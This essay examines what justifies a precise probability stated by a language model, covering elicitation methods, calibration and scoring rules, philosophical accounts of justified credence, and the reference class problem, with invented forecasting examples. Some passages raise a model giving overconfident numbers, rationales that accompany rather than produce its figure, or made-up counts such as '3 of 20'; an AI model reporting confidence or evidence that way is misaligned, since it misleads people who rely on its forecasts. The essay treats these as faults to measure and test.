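# What counts as an adequate justification when an AI states a precise probability

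## What a stated probability claims and how it is scored

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a probability to what they write. A model may give an event a 7% chance, or say it is 95% sure of a date it has just supplied. The number expresses a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%. The model often adds a short paragraph of reasons, called the rationale. Statisticians and philosophers have long asked what makes a person's probability worth believing. The question needs asking again for language models because they arrive at their numbers in an unusual way.

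*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the questions drawn on to test several models, whether X, formerly Twitter, would declare bankruptcy in 2024. In an invented example, a model asked this in early December 2024 answers, "Forecast: 3%. Large companies rarely file for bankruptcy in any given month. X carries heavy debt and has lost advertisers, but its owner can put in more money, and no filing appears imminent."

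That would read just as sensibly with 1% or 8% in place of 3%, and the difference would matter to a bank that had lent X money. To rely on the 3%, the bank would want to know whether "rarely" rests on a count of filings or on an impression, and whether the reasons produced the number or merely accompany it. It would also want to know how often events happen when this model gives them 3%, and whether the same model would have written 8% ten minutes later. Few readers check any of this, but they do respond to the tone. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people adjusted how much they relied on an AI according to how confident it appeared.

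### Three kinds of number

The 3% is a forecast about an event in the world, and after the question's closing date anyone can compare it with what happened. In this case, X did not file. A single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was, since an event with a 3% probability should still happen about one time in thirty-three, but many forecasts can be scored together as they accumulate.

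A model that gives the year of a treaty and adds "90% sure" is estimating how likely its own answer is to be correct. The correct year is already known, so a researcher with an answer key can check thousands of these estimates without waiting for an event to happen.

The two kinds overlap when the question is open-ended. A model asked who will win an election with ten candidates may name one and attach 40%, which is both a forecast and a rating of its own answer. In a field of ten, 40% is a strong opinion, whereas on a yes-or-no question it would mean that "no" is more likely. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by recording the answer, the confidence attached to it, and whether the answer proved correct for each prediction.

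Some claims may never be settled. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's description of the model and its tests) that the model gave itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious. This question has no closing date and no agreed test that would answer it, so the scores described below cannot be applied to this kind of number. Any justification for it has to come from something other than results.

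### How a model comes to output a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. The "3" in "Forecast: 3%" is produced the same way as the words around it, with no separate step to calculate the chance that X goes bankrupt.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is therefore to ask for one. Researchers call the result verbalized confidence. Schoenegger and colleagues asked for an estimate between 0% and 100% in the format "Forecast: X%". The idea goes back at least to 2022, when the OpenAI paper *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* trained GPT-3 to give an answer together with a phrase such as "90% confidence". The stated levels matched the model's accuracy well, and still matched it moderately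 when the questions differed from those in training.

Anyone with a chat window can get a verbalized confidence, but the number shifts with the wording of the request. Schoenegger and colleagues put the same hundred questions to four models under 38 different instructions, with randomness set to zero. The forecasts were on average 11.9 percentage points away from 50% under an instruction meant to guard against anchoring (clinging to an initial figure), and 19.9 points away under an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning (updating a starting probability on evidence). Someone who sees only one number does not see the others that a slightly different request would have produced.

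A researcher can also read a model's token probabilities instead of asking it to state a probability. One method asks the model whether its answer is correct and records the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next token. Another uses the probability of the answer's own tokens. These methods need access that ordinary users seldom have. Token probabilities also apply to strings of text, and the same claim can be worded in many ways, so a model that is confident in its answer may still split its probability between "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". When a model states a percentage, the probability that it writes "3" is different from a probability of 3%. It might have a 40% chance of writing "3" and a 25% chance of writing "5".

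A third method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. If eight answers out of ten give the same year, the agreement is 80%. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) found that this figure often differs from the confidence the model expresses in writing. Repeated queries can produce different answers, while each answer contains no hedge, or a hedge that does not reflect the variation. A user who gets one confident reply cannot tell that the next would have contradicted it.

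High agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it shows only that the model is consistent, and a model can consistently repeat a mistake it has learned. Sarfati and colleagues drew ten answers from Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting, to each of 296 questions at each of ten randomness settings, for 29,600 answers in all. They describe the model as stable but overconfident across the settings.

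Those with access to a model's internal workings can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is right. For one set of probes, Sarfati and colleagues used 11,835 sampled answers, three for each of 3,945 questions, and left the model itself unchanged. The probes' estimates came much closer to the real rate of correct answers than the confidence the models wrote out. This is good evidence that the written number can leave out information present in the model. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the probes were trained on thousands of marked answers to recognize the activations that accompany correct ones.

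### Scoring the numbers

All of these methods yield a number between 0 and 1 and can be scored in the same ways. Here are ten invented yes-or-no forecasts, with two penalties calculated for each.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0.105 |
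| 4 | 10% | yes | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 5 | 60% | yes | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 6 | 60% | yes | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 7 | 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 8 | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 9 | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 90% | yes | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Mean | | | 0.155 | 0.487 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% come true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the forecasts into bins of similar probability, take the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it:

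ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |share that came true − average stated probability|

In the table, one of the four 10% forecasts came true, or 25%, a gap of 0.15. Two of the three 60% forecasts came true, a gap of about 0.07. All three 90% forecasts came true, a gap of 0.10. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group, is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.11. The calculation is the same for ratings of a model's own answers, with "was correct" in place of "came true".

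A forecaster can get a low ECE without being able to tell which events will happen. Six of the ten events happened, so a forecast of 60% for every event would have an ECE of exactly zero.

The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, which means giving higher numbers to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one true case and one false case are drawn at random, the true one has the higher number. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting half. The table allows 24 pairings of an event that happened with one that did not. The event that happened has the higher number in 18 pairings, an equal number in 5, and the lower number in 1, so the AUROC is 20.5 out of 24, or 0.85. The constant forecaster ties every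 time and gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

AUROC, by contrast, doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. If the forecaster in the table had halved every probability, to 5%, 30% and 45%, AUROC would still be 0.85, but ECE would have risen from 0.11 to about 0.36.

The Brier score responds to both faults. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

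Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The forecasts in the table score 0.155, and a constant forecast of 60% scores 0.24. Forecasting 50% every time always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. The four models in the first experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 on questions that closed in December 2024. Those models are old now, but their results show that a system can produce fluent, well-argued forecasts and still score not far below 0.25.

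Squaring the difference gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they state their real credence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is 70%. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.30 for stating 100%, and 0.25 for stating 50%. In general, a forecaster with a real credence q who states a probability p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Without the square, the score would not be proper, because the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

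The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Forecast 4 gave 10% to an event that occurred, so its penalty is −ln(0.1) = 2.303, nearly half of the table's total of 4.87. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most at the extremes. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01% rather than 1%, the squared error rises only from 0.980 to 0.9998, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. After a forecast of 0%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful when the difference between a model's "one in a hundred" and its "one in ten thousand" matters.

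Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster. If forecast 4 had had the opposite outcome, the Brier score would have fallen by half, to 0.075.

These formulas are also used in training. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Sarfati and colleagues point out that this reward does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so training can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. One remedy they describe is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, in which the model states a confidence with each answer and the reward includes a Brier term. The model then maximizes its reward by stating its actual probability of being right.

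### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published how they want their models to express confidence. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, and its section on honesty asks for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". It adds that Claude should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. These are separate demands, because a model could report its confidence honestly and still be wrong far more often than that confidence implies. Anthropic also wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behavior, which is the closest either company comes to a rule about rationales. The company acknowledges in the preface to the online version that its models may not always live up to the document.

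OpenAI (2025) gives more detailed guidance in the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models. The assistant should convey uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. By default it should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. It should give uncertain quantities as round numbers or ranges. For example, it may say that "over 100" species of large animals are extinct, but "127" is a violation. OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision on 18 August 2026 removed guidance written for older models and added a section on being clear about capabilities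 and limits, so the wording on uncertainty may have changed.

Neither Anthropic's honesty section nor OpenAI's 2025 guidance on uncertainty calls for a model to show how it got from evidence to a number. A model that is asked for a probability and answers only "3%" would satisfy both if that number matches its actual confidence.

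## Three accounts of what justifies a probability

Philosophers disagree about whether a "3%" stated without reasons needs anything more, partly because "justification" can mean either being justified in holding a belief or being able to show that it is justified. A bank teller who has handled notes for thirty years may be justified in being 95% sure that a note is fake, yet unable to say how they can tell. A good barrister, by contrast, can build a respectable case for a number that was made up.

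William Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from justifying it before presenting his own theory, because he thought the two were so easy to confuse. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman left open whether a person with a justified belief can state a justification for it, or even has anything that can be called a justification.

A person can also have good evidence for a probability without holding it because of that evidence. *What is justified credence?* (Pettigrew 2018) describes two people who are 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that about nine in ten days like today were followed by a sunny one. Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. Suppose Halim has seen the same weather as Aafira. His evidence then supports 90%, which philosophers call propositional justification, but his confidence isn't based on that evidence, so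 he lacks doxastic justification. Similarly, the reasons in a model's rationale can support 3% even though something else produced that number.

### Matching the evidence

Feldman and Conee (1985) argue in *Evidentialism* that the quality of a person's evidence determines whether a belief is justified, and that the right attitude is the one that fits the evidence. This means that stronger evidence for a claim calls for a higher credence in it. The attitude must fit both the evidence it rests on and any larger body of evidence the person has.

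The view explains why a credence can become unjustified even if the person who holds it hasn't changed. A 3% credence that a company will go bankrupt might be sensible on Monday but indefensible on Tuesday, after its lenders have called in their loans. It would be indefensible even if the company survived.

This account also handles a case from Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*. Jack knowingly says something true 60% of the time and something false the other 40%. Someone who knows this, and nothing else about what Jack has just said, should be 60% confident in it. Jack's statement is already either true or false, but the listener's evidence supports 60% confidence.

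Jack is an easy case because the evidence about his habits includes a percentage. The same is true of a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses. Even very thin evidence can support a specific number. Almost nobody knows whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, and 50% seems right. But *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing in this evidence seems to favor 44% over 38% as the probability an onlooker should give to the next object being toothpaste.

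Some philosophers conclude that the onlooker should have no exact credence, while Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has one. Even if Elga is right, his argument does not determine which number the onlooker should choose. Most questions people put to a forecasting model fall between the coin and the jellyfish. Heavy debt and lost advertisers bear on whether X will go bankrupt, but they don't obviously favor 3% over 2% or 5%.

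An evidentialist could reply that evidence supports a claim to some exact degree as a matter of logic, whether or not anyone can work out that degree. Philosophers call this degree logical probability. Tang is wary of relying on it because attempts to define it have met many objections. If logical probability only means the confidence a person ought to have given the evidence, the explanation is circular.

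### Matching the frequencies

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by how it came about. In the original version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, such as eyesight in good light. A credence of 60% is neither true nor false, so it needs an adapted test. Frank Ramsey provided one in an essay published in 1931. He proposed judging a habit of thought by how close the degree of belief it produces is to the proportion of cases in which the habit leads to truth.

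Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argues that the Brier score gives the wrong answer when used to measure this. He imagines a birdwatcher who sees a blue patch in a tree and becomes 95% confident that it is a blue jay. Few other things in trees are blue, so such a patch is a jay 95% of the time. A red patch makes the birdwatcher 70% confident of a cardinal. Berries are red too, so a red patch is a cardinal only 70% of the time. Dunn also imagines someone who sees the blue patch and becomes only 60% confident of a jay.

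Both of the birdwatcher's credences are exactly as high as they should be, and the 60% is much too low. Yet the 60% gets a better Brier score than the 70%, because jays are easier to identify than cardinals. The Brier score is the sum of two parts, and separating them shows what has happened:

Brier score = Σ (n/N)(r − b)² + Σ (n/N) r(1 − r)

Here b is a credence that the process produces, n is the number of claims that receive it, r is the share of those claims that are true, and N is the total number of claims. The left-hand sum measures calibration. The right-hand sum, called refinement, measures how mixed true and false claims are among claims that receive the same credence. Lower values are better for both sums.

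| What the person sees | Credence | Share true | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch, thinks "jay" | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Red patch, thinks "cardinal" | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Blue patch, thinks "jay" | 60% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 | 0.0475 |

Dunn therefore identifies reliability with the calibration part. This is the best thing about the reliabilist account for anyone who deals in forecasts, because a process that produces probabilities of 60% can be just as reliable as one that produces probabilities of 99%. Dunn gives the example of a witness who is 60% confident that an attacker had brown hair. A juror should not treat that report as poorly justified merely because the number is moderate.

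A process can have a good record without being reliable. Dunn imagines a professor who lies to the first, third and fifth students who visit each day and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. Jane has always happened to arrive second, fourth or sixth, so everything she has learned from him is true, but only by luck. Dunn's test therefore covers the credences a process would have produced in similar circumstances as well as those it did produce.

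Calibration also seems insufficient for justification. In one example, 70 of 100 patients with swollen fingers have a fracture. One method gives every patient a 70% chance of a fracture. Another also considers pain, giving 90% to the 50 patients in a lot of pain, 45 of whom have fractures, and 50% to the 50 in little pain, 25 of whom do. If those proportions hold generally, both methods are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would choose the one that considers pain. Dunn answers that the methods are equally reliable but differ in another virtue, which is measured by refinement (0.17 for the method that considers pain and 0.21 for the other). He grants that a doctor who could use either method would be better justified in using the one that considers more evidence.

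That concession brings him close to Tang, who builds evidence into the account from the start. For Tang, a credence is justified if it rests on some ground, such as an experience or a memory, and claims resting on that kind of ground are true about as often as the credence implies. The person must also have no fuller ground that would give a different frequency. Someone who sees an elephant and is 95% sure it is there fails this condition if they also remember taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. Tang leaves "about as often" vague and lets the standard vary with context. This vagueness matters a lot for small probabilities, since a tolerance of five percentage points would let both 3% and 8% be justified on the same ground.

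Pettigrew finds a flaw in the condition about fuller grounds. Suppose two people are 50% confident that a fair die has landed on an even number, and both base this only on the die's being fair. One has also heard that the number is 2 or 3. The other has heard separately that it is below 4 and that it is above 1. Given only that the number is below 4, the chance that it is even is one third, so the second person fails Tang's condition and the first meets it, though they know the same facts. Pettigrew would instead judge any credence in two ways. It is doxastically justified if it matches the frequency for the ground it is based on, and propositionally justified if it matches the frequency for all the grounds the person has.

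Pettigrew also asks why a credence should match a frequency rather than, say, the share of people with the same evidence who believe the claim. He answers that calibration is worth having because it makes a credence as accurate as the person's grounds allow. Under a proper score such as Brier's, the credence that matches the frequency for those grounds has the best expected score. He argues that Dunn's and Tang's versions give no comparable reason, though all three versions pick out the same credences once the details are repaired.

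The hardest problem for reliabilists is deciding which process produced a given credence. In Tang's example, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and becomes 90% confident of it. Her process can be described as relying on what a human being said, what a teacher said, what her biology teacher said about Darwin, or what someone said in a low-pitched voice. Each description covers a different set of statements, with a different proportion of true ones, so her 90% may be justified under one description and not under another. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is closely related to the reference class problem, the difficulty of choosing which past cases to count.

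The reference class problem arises for the 3% forecast about X. Suppose that events to which the model gives 3% happen 3% of the time overall, but bankruptcies to which it gives 3% happen 8% of the time. The forecast is then well calibrated if grouped with all the model's forecasts, but badly calibrated if grouped only with its bankruptcy forecasts. The reference class may also need to specify the wording of the request, since Schoenegger and colleagues found that wording changes the probabilities models give.

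Alston's solution, which Tang adopts provisionally, is to ask which features of the input the actual mechanism responds to. If Ida would have been just as confident had her teacher spoken in a high voice, the pitch is irrelevant. Pettigrew prefers a solution from Juan Comesaña, who describes the process by the evidence the belief rests on. Both solutions require finding out what the number depended on, which a list of past scores does not show.

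### What a speaker owes a listener

Stating a credence, unlike merely holding one, invites someone else to rely on it. Timothy Williamson's rule for assertion is that one should say only what one knows to be true. Kvanvig notes in *Norms of Assertion* that the rule is still controversial and that all sides allow exceptions, such as when a life is at stake. Kvanvig rejects the rule in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*.

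According to Sarah Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), a forecaster who says "3%" may know that the chance of the company failing is 3% without knowing whether it will fail. If so, the rule doesn't forbid most forecasts, as it first seems to. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Moss gives the example of a 40% credence that someone called Jones smokes. She treats this credence as a belief in its own right, with a probability as part of what is believed, and holds that it can amount to knowledge just as an ordinary belief can.

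Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, explains what happens when someone asserts a probabilistic belief. The people in a conversation take a range of probability assignments seriously. If one of them says "it will probably rain" and the others accept it, they discard every assignment that puts rain at 50% or below. They would discard far more if they accepted "there is a 3% chance of rain", keeping only the assignments that give exactly 3%.

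The best argument for this view is that people act on probabilities and criticize one another for ignoring them. Easwaran (2018), in a review also titled *Probabilistic Knowledge*, describes someone who knows that a restaurant is probably to the left. Walking right would be irrational, even though the person doesn't know that the restaurant is on the left. Knowing that it probably is seems to make the choice irrational. The view also separates knowledge from luck. A forecaster who picked 3% out of a hat would not know that the chance was 3%, even if careful study would have led to the same figure.

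Easwaran's example also shows the main difficulty. People can only know what is true, and the restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so it is unclear how it could be true that it is probably to the left. Moss's answer, roughly, is that calling "it will probably rain" true is just saying that it will probably rain. This lets her keep the link between knowledge and truth, but it gives a listener nothing to check, because a bank that asks whether "3%" is true is only asking whether to be 3% confident.

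Probabilities about individual people raise a further problem. If 90% of the birds that make a certain sound are yellow, a listener can know that the bird now calling is probably yellow. But it seems wrong to say that a particular spectator at a rodeo probably got in without paying, even if 90% of the spectators did. Moss argues that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that an individual may differ from the group. Greco agrees, but points out that courts convict on eyewitness evidence that could also be mistaken, and that the duty does not settle which doubts a court may set aside.

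The rule does not oblige a speaker to volunteer reasons, since it requires knowledge, and knowledge can be hard to put into words. Still, "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, and a speaker who has no answer gives the listener some reason to doubt that the speaker knows.

### One number without reasons

Suppose a model has made two thousand forecasts about companies. Events it put at 3% happened about 3% of the time, and it gave clearly higher probabilities to the companies that failed than to those that didn't. When someone asks about X, the model outputs only "3%".

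For a reliabilist, that record is nearly enough to justify the number. The missing rationale doesn't count against it, and the only remaining doubts are whether the record is partly due to luck and whether X resembles the other companies. Dunn's test also requires only a process that produces numbers, so it applies whether or not a language model has beliefs. Critics of reliabilism would cite Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, who has reliable visions but no reason to think they are reliable. Many people feel that the clairvoyant's beliefs are unjustified. The model may be in a similar position, but the bank that lent X money is not, because it has seen the record.

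An evidentialist would withhold judgment on the model's number without knowing what information the model had and whether 3% fits it. The two thousand old forecasts contain no information about X's finances. The bank's own credence is easier to assess because the bank, like Jack's listener, knows how often this source's 3% forecasts come true. If it knows nothing else about X, then 3% fits its evidence. The bank can therefore be justified in believing the 3% figure even if the model was not justified in giving it.

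Williamson's rule, as extended by Moss, permits the model to say "3%" if it knows that the chance is 3%. Its record is some evidence that it knows this, if language models can have knowledge at all. If the bank asks how it knows, the model can cite that record. This would be a fair defense of the model as a source, but it would give the bank no information about X.

The accounts disagree more if the model's prompt included a news report from that morning that X's lenders had refused to extend its loans, and the report had no effect on the number. Such reports may be rare enough that the model's forecasts stay well calibrated overall, in which case the 3% still passes Dunn's test if the process is described broadly. It fails Tang's test because the model had a fuller ground that supported a higher figure. Pettigrew would call the 3% doxastically but not propositionally justified, provided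 it matched the frequency for the evidence it was based on. An evidentialist would reject it, and few people would call it knowledge.

The bank would have no reason to object if it saw only "3%" and an excellent record. If the model had listed the evidence behind its number, a loan officer who had read the morning's news could have noticed that the lenders' refusal was missing.

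## From a reference class to a number

A forecaster who lists evidence must also show a calculation to explain why that evidence supports 3% rather than 8%. The calculation usually starts from a count of similar past cases and adjusts it for the details of the present one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped run the Good Judgment Project, recommends much the same procedure. The project won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) summarizes his advice to begin with the "outside view" (how often this kind of thing happens), then adjust with the "inside view" (what is particular about this case), and break hard questions into easier ones.

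### A worked example

Suppose an airport is deciding whether to keep giving credit to Corvane Air, an invented regional airline, and asks a language model how likely Corvane is to stop flying within twelve months. The model first needs a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with the new one. In the records for this example, which are also invented, 4 of 60 regional airlines stopped flying within a year. Corvane has lost money two years running, and 3 of the 20 airlines that had done so stopped flying. It also has a large loan due this year, and 2 of the 5 loss-making airlines with such a loan due stopped flying.

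The base rate is the share of cases in the class in which the event happened. For all 60 airlines it is 6.7%. Raw shares behave badly when the counts are small, since no failures among five airlines would give a probability of zero. A common remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary survival to the count:

probability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here k is the number of failures and n is the number of cases. The rule amounts to assuming, before seeing any cases, that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. That is a strange assumption for airlines, since most survive any given year, and it affects the estimate most when the class is small. With no failures in five cases, for example, the rule gives 14%.

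Now for the adjustment. Corvane has begun paying its fuel supplier late. Of the 4 airlines that failed, 2 had paid late beforehand, or 50%. Of the 56 that survived, 14 had, or 25%. Late payment is therefore twice as common among airlines about to fail, and this factor of two is its likelihood ratio. To apply it, the model converts the base rate into odds, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of survival, and multiplies:

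odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the airline fails ÷ probability of the evidence if it survives)

| Reference class | Failed | Base rate by Laplace's rule | Odds before | Odds after | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regional airlines | 4 of 60 | 8% | 5 to 57 | 10 to 57 | 15% |
| Loss-making airlines | 3 of 20 | 18% | 4 to 18 | 8 to 18 | 31% |
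| Loss-making airlines with a large loan due | 2 of 5 | 43% | 3 to 4 | 6 to 4 | 60% |

The late payments raise the probability by 7, 13 or 17 percentage points, depending on the row. Moving from the top row to the bottom row raises it by 35 points, even without the late payments. The late payments double the odds, while the change of class multiplies them by more than 8. A model could get the likelihood ratio right, show every step of the multiplication, and still give an answer that depends mostly on its initial choice of reference class.

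Updating on late payment is a way of narrowing the class to airlines that paid late. Sixteen of the 60 airlines paid late, and 2 of those 16 failed, which is 12.5%. Doubling the raw odds of 4 to 56 gives 8 to 56, which is also 12.5%. A forecaster who has used a fact to choose the class therefore must not count it again as evidence. A news story about Corvane's loan should not move the 43% much, because every airline in that class had a large loan due.

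Using the same likelihood ratio in all three rows is also a shortcut. Airlines with heavy losses and a loan to repay are probably short of cash whether or not they survive. If half the survivors in that class had also paid late, late payment would not be evidence of failure there, and the estimate would stay at 43%. Five cases are too few to tell.

One way to check the result is to break the event into parts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Corvane's lender refuses to extend the loan, a 60% chance that no other investor steps in if the lender refuses, and an 80% chance that the money runs out within the year if both happen. Multiplying these gives 24%. Corvane could also fail for another reason, such as an accident or a strike. A 3% chance of that in the remaining cases brings the total to about 26%, which is closest to the 31% from the loss-making airlines.

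The agreement is only slightly reassuring, because raising each of the three main guesses by ten points brings the total to 40%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 17%. Each part also needs its own reference class, for example to estimate how often lenders refuse airlines. A forecaster can also easily break up the wrong question. Kokotajlo repeats Tetlock's example of a question about whether at least one test for polonium in Yasser Arafat's body would come back positive. A forecaster could easily end up answering whether Israel would have been willing to assassinate him.

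### The reference class problem

The arithmetic doesn't determine which row the airport should use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That rules out "airlines exactly like Corvane", a class with one member, but it doesn't settle whether 20 cases are enough, or 5.

Sometimes there is no narrowest class. In Bolinger's version of the rodeo case, only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts present paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if he is classed as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian, and neither of the two smaller groups contains the other. (The numbers do contain a clue. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so at least one Canadian scout did. If Alfred is the only one,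 he paid. Real data are seldom so obliging.)

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects every account of probability that gives useful guidance, though many people think it affects only frequentists, who define probability as a share of cases. Someone who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief can avoid it by allowing any that are consistent with one another, but then the theory provides no guidance at the airport. If the theory requires degrees of belief to fit the evidence about airlines, we again have to decide which airlines to count.

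Hájek separates the problem of what the probability of Corvane's failure really is from the problem of which figure to act on. He dissolves the first by treating probability as always relative to something, as distance is, so "8% given that it is a regional airline" and "43% given its losses and its loan" can both be true. He concedes that the second remains, and doctors face it too. Jonathan Fuller has proposed that they treat a patient's risk as a credence about that patient, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, replies that the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should constrain the credence. Someone who calls a model's 3% a credence must make the same kind of choice.

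One compromise is to use several classes. In one instruction, Schoenegger and colleagues told their models to think of different reference classes, estimate a probability for each, and average the estimates, weighted by how informative each class was about the case. For Corvane, weights of 60%, 30% and 10% from the top row to the bottom give 24%, and the same weights in reverse give 47%. Averaging guards against relying wholly on a bad class, but the AI then has to justify its weights instead of its choice of a single class.

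Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, is less worried about this. He argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which first reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably by classifying her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looking up the figure. Other doctors might have used other categories. Even the odds on a roulette wheel depend on ignoring how the ball is moving. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took this motion into account, and they used the device successfully in casinos.

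Höltgen considers probabilities useful when they are calibrated in a broad sense, meaning that over a set of events that matters to the user, they add up to the number that occur. The airport can test its probabilities this way. Giving all 60 airlines an 8% chance of failure predicts about five failures, and four occurred. But among the 20 loss-making airlines, the same 8% predicts only 1.6 failures, and three occurred. An airport that deals mainly with struggling airlines therefore has some reason to reject the top row, though a gap of one or two failures could easily be chance.

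The test becomes much more powerful with more data. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that two forecasters who agree on the data cannot keep disagreeing about large numbers of cases. Suppose two models give failure probabilities for 10,000 companies, and for 1,000 of these model A's figures are all well below model B's, averaging 8% against 18%. Those 1,000 companies form their own reference class, whose failures can be counted. If 150 of them failed, a rate of 15%, then A was seven points too low on average and B three points too high. Adding seven points to A's figures for those companies and subtracting three from B's improves both Brier scores.

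The forecasters then look for another large group on which the corrected models disagree, and repeat the procedure. Each round lowers the Brier score of at least one model. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the process has to end, and it ends only when the models nearly agree on nearly every case. The counts are reliable only with enough data, and bringing two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases takes about 34,000 examples.

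Roth and colleagues promise that models can be brought into agreement, not that they will find the true probabilities. Rainfall records cannot distinguish a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain from one in which God chose the wet days at random at the start of time. Two models that both assign 50% have no disagreement to resolve, even if another forecaster could be more accurate than both. The reconciled models also still differ on 1% of people, including Kasey. Roth and colleagues answer that there are few enough such people for an institution to refer them to experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

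This seems a good answer for a developer with tens of thousands of settled forecasts, who could use the method to find the kinds of question on which one of two models is wrong. It does little for the airport, which has four failures to learn from. The method also assumes that both sides agree on which population the cases come from. If the question is whether X would declare bankruptcy, one person could reasonably choose technology companies and another could choose companies bought with borrowed money.

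A language model can also write "3 of 20" without having counted anything. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* points out that there is usually a class available for whatever answer one likes, so a model could settle on a figure and then find a class to match. Scoring the final forecast would not reveal either fault, because a made-up count can happen to be close and two errors can cancel. To test a model's choice of class directly, researchers would need questions for which they had already compiled the past cases. They could then compare the model's counts with the records, and reword the question to see whether the model switched classes.

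### Multiplying guesses: People v. Collins

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Brooks saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbor saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car, driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Police arrested a married couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description. The identifications were weak, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, by which the chance that several independent events all occur is the product of their separate chances.

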